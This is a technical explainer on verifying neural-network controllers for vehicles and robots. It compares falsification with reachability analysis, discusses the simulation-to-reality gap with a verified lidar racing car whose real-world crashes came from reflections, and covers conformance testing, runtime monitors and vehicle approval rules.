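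In a demonstration, RampoNN found a fault in a simple engine controller in 40 seconds. A developer added a safety mode, and RampoNN found a new fault in the switch to that mode after about a minute. It then ran for 17 minutes on a third version and found nothing. Where the bounds were positive, this result proves that there is no fault, provided that the assumed limit on the plant model's error is correct. S-TaLiRo may have missed faults in any sequences that only it examined.

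### Five points of comparison

The table compares falsification by simulation with forward reachability analysis, the method that the competition's tools use for their proofs.

| | Falsification | Reachability analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | a counterexample, or no answer | a proof of safety, or "unknown" |
| Guarantee | a confirmed counterexample proves the model unsafe; safe random runs can only limit the probability of failure | covers every permitted start and disturbance up to the time limit |
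| Model access | a simulator that accepts inputs and returns outputs | the plant's equations and the network's weights |
| System size | any system that a computer can simulate, though more inputs make failures harder to find | in 2026, up to 12 state variables and about 1,000 neurons |
| Cost | under 7 seconds for the competition's failures, but potentially millions of runs for rare ones | from a millisecond to 58 minutes for the competition's proofs |

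Some methods combine features of simulation and reachability. Bak and Tran's backward search, for example, can both prove safety and find real collisions. It only has to run the networks, so their size matters little. But it needs exact equations for the plant, and the state must have few variables because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The table also leaves out human work. CORA's developers tuned its settings for every benchmark, and JuliaReach's developers chose different tolerances and ways of splitting the starting set. A falsification tool needs less preparation if a simulator already exists, although its user still has to choose the input parameterisation. For a system without usable equations, such as a supplier's compiled simulator, an engineer would have to build a model before attempting a proof.

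## Does a result about the model hold for the real system?

Simulation and reachability analysis both produce results about a model, and the real car or aircraft may behave differently. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) review 235 studies of this difference and describe two ways it can mislead engineers. A simulator that is more benign than reality gives false confidence, because real failures don't occur in it. A simulator with faults of its own raises false alarms, so engineers spend time on failures the real system doesn't have.

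| Part of the model | Typical simplification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plant equations | leave out some forces | the cruise control benchmark has air drag but no hills |
| Timing | commands arrive instantly and on schedule | most of the competition's loops |
| Sensors | measurements equal the true state | Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu |
| Numerical precision | finite time steps and rounded numbers | any ordinary simulator |
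| Range of conditions | fixed limits on starts and inputs | a lead car that always brakes with a command of −2 |

### Modelling choices that change a verdict

The competition's single pendulum meets its requirement with sampled control, which holds each command for only 0.05 seconds, but fails in immrax's continuous version of the loop. Sasaki and colleagues report that in immrax's violating run, the pendulum starts at the highest permitted angle and speed and is still outside the target range after half a second.

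It may seem odd that faster feedback did worse. A small invented loop shows how this can happen. The plant is x' = u, the controller is u = −x, and x starts at 1 and must be at most 0.6 after half a second:

continuous feedback: x(0.5) = e^(−0.5) = 0.607

a new command every 0.05 seconds: x(0.5) = 0.95^10 = 0.599

The sampled loop passes because each held command comes from a slightly earlier, larger x and so pushes a little too hard. The same effect may explain the pendulum, though Sasaki and colleagues don't analyse the cause. Sampling can also do harm. With a period of 2.1 seconds, each period multiplies x by −1.1, so the sampled loop swings ever more widely, while the continuous loop always settles. A proof therefore has to use the timing of the actual controller. (Attitude control, another benchmark, is less clear. Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as "falsified" in a table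 but describe it as verified in the text.)

Real controllers also have imperfect timing. *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026) isolates the effect of message delays. The controllers ran in ordinary robot software, but the machine was simulated with the same learned model that the developers had used to create the controllers. The delays alone lowered the success rate of the reinforcement learning controllers when the task demanded high precision. They did not reduce the accuracy of a controller based on the optimisation method iCEM.

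Checking a signal only at certain moments can create false counterexamples. Suppose the gap between two cars must reach 8 metres at some point in 10 seconds, and a tool checks it every 5 seconds. If the tool finds gaps of 7, 6 and 7 metres, it reports a violation, although the gap may have reached 8.2 metres at second 8. This explains why the competition's checker could not confirm some of FalCAuN's counterexamples. Khandait and colleagues add that FalCAuN can also use the highest and lowest values between the checked points, but this removes the error only if the formula has no nested temporal operators. A simple "always" requirement doesn't produce these false counterexamples, because a violation at a checked moment is real.

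The method that advances the plant in time matters too. Forward Euler integration, which the neural-network category uses to define discrete-time versions of its benchmarks, moves the state in a straight line during each step:

x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k)) · Δt

For an undamped plant that swings once per second, each integration step of 0.01 seconds enlarges the swing by a factor of √(1 + (2π · 0.01)²), or about 1.002. After 10 seconds the simulated swings are seven times too large, so a search could report a failure caused entirely by the integration method.

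A simulator can also differ from its own written specification. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied a highway car with a neural controller. They proved that a single-lane model stays free of collisions for unlimited time, even when reaction times and brake force vary. In the process, they found inconsistencies between the case study's specification and its simulator, and many counterexamples that pointed to problems in the training environment.

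### A racing car with a verified controller

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) verified neural controllers for a small racing car and then used them to drive the car. The car's lidar measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along many laser rays, and the network turns these distances into a steering angle ten times a second. The throttle stays constant, which limits the car to about 2.4 metres per second.

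The plant model has four state variables, two for position and one each for speed and heading. The sensor model calculates each ray's length from the car's position and the hallway walls. This calculation is difficult for a reachability tool because a small uncertainty in the heading can have a large effect on a reading. If a wall is 1 metre to the side, a ray at 75 degrees from the perpendicular is 3.86 metres long and a ray at 76 degrees is 4.13 metres long, so one degree of uncertainty in the heading makes the reading uncertain by 27 centimetres. Near a corner, a ray may also hit different walls depending on the car's state, and the tool has to follow each case separately.

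The car started anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway and drove for 7 seconds, through one right-angle turn. It had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve controllers on 21 lidar rays, where a full scan has 1,081, using two reinforcement learning algorithms (DDPG and TD3) and two network sizes. Their tool, Verisig, cut the starting range into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, or narrower if the proof failed, and verified ten of the twelve controllers. By the reported averages, each successful proof took between about 50 and 470 hours of processor time, which a computer could spread over many cores. Verisig spent roughly 90 per cent of that time on the plant and sensor models rather than the network. With 41 rays, it verified 98 of 100 pieces for one controller, and with 61 rays it finished none.

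The real hallway had the same dimensions as the model, and each of the twelve controllers drove ten runs in each of two settings. In one, the team had covered most of the reflective surfaces. In the other, they left the hallway as it was. The table adds up the runs in which the car did not hit a wall:

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified with 0.5 cm pieces | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
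| 3 verified with 0.2 cm pieces | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| 2 not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The verified controllers crashed in 10 of 100 runs with the surfaces covered and in 36 of 100 runs in the unmodified hallway, where one controller crashed in all ten of its runs. If the model had been exact, all 200 runs would have been safe. These counts use a weaker standard than the proof, since a car that passed 10 centimetres from a wall still counted as safe.

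The main cause was reflection. When a surface deflects a laser ray, the lidar receives no echo and registers the way as clear. The model did not include this fault, but it was accurate for rays that did return, with more than 90 per cent of readings within 5 centimetres of its prediction. Ivanov and colleagues then added the fault to their simulator by dropping five random rays near the turn. Four controllers tested this way stayed safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of the simulations. On the real car, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten unmodified runs. The simulator could have predicted which controllers would do badly on the real car if its builders had known to include the fault.

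Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving where few reflections occurred. However, the two unverified controllers crashed only once in 20 covered runs, which weakens this conclusion. In the unmodified hallway, the controllers that needed no finer splitting did better, perhaps because their steering was less sensitive to small changes in the input. But six of those seven were trained with TD3, so the training algorithm could also explain the difference.

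### Recent hardware tests

Verified controllers have failed on simpler machines as well. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) tested only verified controllers on a real cart-pole. The controller trained with standard reinforcement learning was severely unstable at 100 commands per second. The paper's own small networks transferred better to the hardware.

In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) compared a simulator with a real car performing a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees. The controller, which is not a neural network, steps through five fixed commands, and learning determines when it switches. It had succeeded in 90.11 per cent of trials under its training conditions. In 1,152 simulated trials with different weather, starting states and switching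 thresholds, 16.9 per cent ended with the car settled and on the right heading.

Some of that drop may not carry over to the road. A quarter of the trials began half a second after the simulator had placed the car in the scene. None of these passed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension after being placed, which doesn't happen to a real car.

The team then drove two real J-turns at about 6 metres per second, a speed at which the simulator predicted that the turn could succeed:

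| Quantity | Real runs | Mean of accepted simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° and 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 1.55 and 4.88 | 17.03 |
| Peak roll angle | 2.63° and 1.94° | 0.246° |

The simulated and real headings matched. The accelerations differed partly because the simulated cars went faster, but speed cannot explain why the real car rolled about ten times as far under a much smaller force. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. An engineer could therefore put some trust in this simulator's results about heading, but not about rolling over. The team chose conditions in which the simulator predicted no danger and did not replay any of the simulated failures, so the two runs test only a predicted success.

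Some newer driving simulators use neural networks to generate the camera images. *X-World 1.6* (2026), a report on one such simulator by its developers, includes a paired review of how faithfully it reproduced known failures compared with an earlier version. The newer version did about equally well in most cases, better in some and worse in others. An update can improve a learned simulator overall but stop it from reproducing a particular failure, so engineers have to rerun their saved counterexamples after each update.

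These studies measure different things, so it is hard to say how large the gap usually is. Lambertenghi and colleagues sort the measurements into families, such as sensor readings, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies they cover report measurements from more than one family, and even reporting several doesn't show which discrepancy changed a test's verdict.

### Adding the error to the model

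The most direct remedy is to include the model's error as a disturbance w:

x' = f(x, u) + w, with |w| ≤ W

A proof then holds for every plant whose motion stays within W of the equations at every moment. The competition's unicycle benchmark has such a term in one equation, with a W of only 0.0001.

The cost is a larger reachable set. In the cruise control benchmark, suppose that the ego car's real acceleration exceeds the model's by a constant a, and that later commands don't compensate. After t seconds, the car is a·t²/2 further forward and a·t faster, so the safety margin shrinks by

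a · (t²/2 + 1.4 · t)

At 5 seconds this is 19.5·a, or almost 10 metres when a is 0.5 m/s². A good controller would correct much of this error, but the tool has to track the correction precisely for its bounds to reflect it. If W is too large, the tool will return "unknown" or the requirement will actually fail.

A simple bound on each ray's error works badly for the racing car's lidar. A wall 1 metre away can read as 5 metres, the sensor's maximum range, and if every ray could be wrong by that much, the readings would carry almost no information. Limiting the number of faulty rays is more realistic but leaves many cases to check. There are 20,349 ways to pick five missing rays out of 21, and the choice can change at each of the 70 control steps.

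### Conformance testing

To choose W, or to decide whether a model is good enough, engineers can use conformance testing, which runs the model and the real system with the same inputs and compares their outputs. Suppose the cruise control model's gap is always within 1 metre of the real one, and its speed within 0.5 metres per second. The real safety margin is then at most 1.7 metres lower than the model's, so a proof that the model's margin always stays above 1.7 metres would also show that the car's margin stays above zero. The comparison can also allow a time shift, so a real car that reacts 0.1 seconds late still counts as close. The model's margin must then stay above 1.7 metres for 5.1 seconds instead of 5.

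Tests cannot show that the difference between the model and the real system always stays within the tolerance, because they measure it only in the runs that engineers carry out. If random runs all stay within the tolerance, engineers can only put an upper bound on how often future runs will exceed it, so the conclusion about the real system is statistical, even though the proof about the model is not. Each run also takes time on an instrumented machine, and a retrained controller may take the plant into states that the earlier runs never reached.

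Paired runs can also correct an estimated failure rate:

real failure rate ≈ simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Paired trials, which run the same test in simulation and on the real system, can be used to correct a simulated failure rate. Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 simulations fail, and 100 paired trials produce five real failures and three simulated ones (invented numbers). The real system failed 2 percentage points more often in the paired trials, so the corrected rate is 4 per cent. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that Badithela and colleagues used paired trials in 2025 to get valid confidence intervals for the performance of real robots. This reduced the number of hardware trials they needed by only 20 to 25 per cent compared with testing on hardware alone.

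### Replaying counterexamples

Running a counterexample on the real machine is the surest way to tell whether it is a false alarm, but a run that reproduces the violation may wreck the machine. A run that shows no violation is hard to interpret. The steam condenser's pressure left its permitted band by only about 0.002, and a slightly different starting state or a little sensor noise could hide a violation that small.

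Engineers can reduce the risk by replacing part of the simulation with real hardware. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the actual control computer runs against a simulated plant, which exposes timing faults but not errors in the plant equations. Engineers can also test how a real car reacts to virtual traffic, but this requires a test track and extra equipment. Small-scale cars are cheaper, but Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that results from them may not transfer to full-size vehicles.

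An easier way to filter out false failures is to repeat each failure in other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This requires three working versions of every scenario, and agreement between simulators doesn't guarantee that a result holds for the real system. For example, three simulators that don't model lidar reflections would all miss the racing car's crashes. The filter can also discard a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces.

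### Monitoring the assumptions

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. For a model with a disturbance bound, it can compare each measured state with the model's prediction F from the previous one:

|x(k+1) − F(x(k), u(k))| ≤ D

Here D is the largest difference that the permitted disturbance can cause in one control period. If the observed difference exceeds D, the proof no longer applies, and the system must switch to a backup such as braking. Prebet and colleagues present their formal car model as a basis for such monitors.

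The calculation takes little computing time. The bigger difficulties are the backup controller, which needs its own safety argument, and false alarms, which interrupt normal operation. The monitor also depends on the sensors. On the racing car, it might flag any ray that reads 5 metres while its neighbours read 1, but the opening of a side corridor can produce the same pattern. It would also have little time to react, because at 2.4 metres per second the car travels 24 centimetres between scans, most of the 30-centimetre clearance that the proof guaranteed.

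### What approval rules require of simulation

Under approval rules, simulation counts as safety evidence only when physical tests support it. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, lets manufacturers simulate scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or road. They must show what the simulation tool covers, that it is valid for the scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests. As adopted in 2022, the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires a wider assessment of a simulation's credibility, covering the tool's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose.

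In the United States, 14 CFR 25.21 requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to use flight tests or "calculations based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing" to show that they meet the requirements on flight performance and handling. The rule predates neural controllers and does not mention them.

Two international standards for road vehicles cover different hazards that such evidence has to address. According to Chandra Shekar and colleagues, ISO 26262 deals with hardware and software faults, while ISO 21448 deals with systems that perform badly even though nothing has broken. The racing car's crashes fit the second description, because a lidar that gets no echo from a reflective surface is working as designed.
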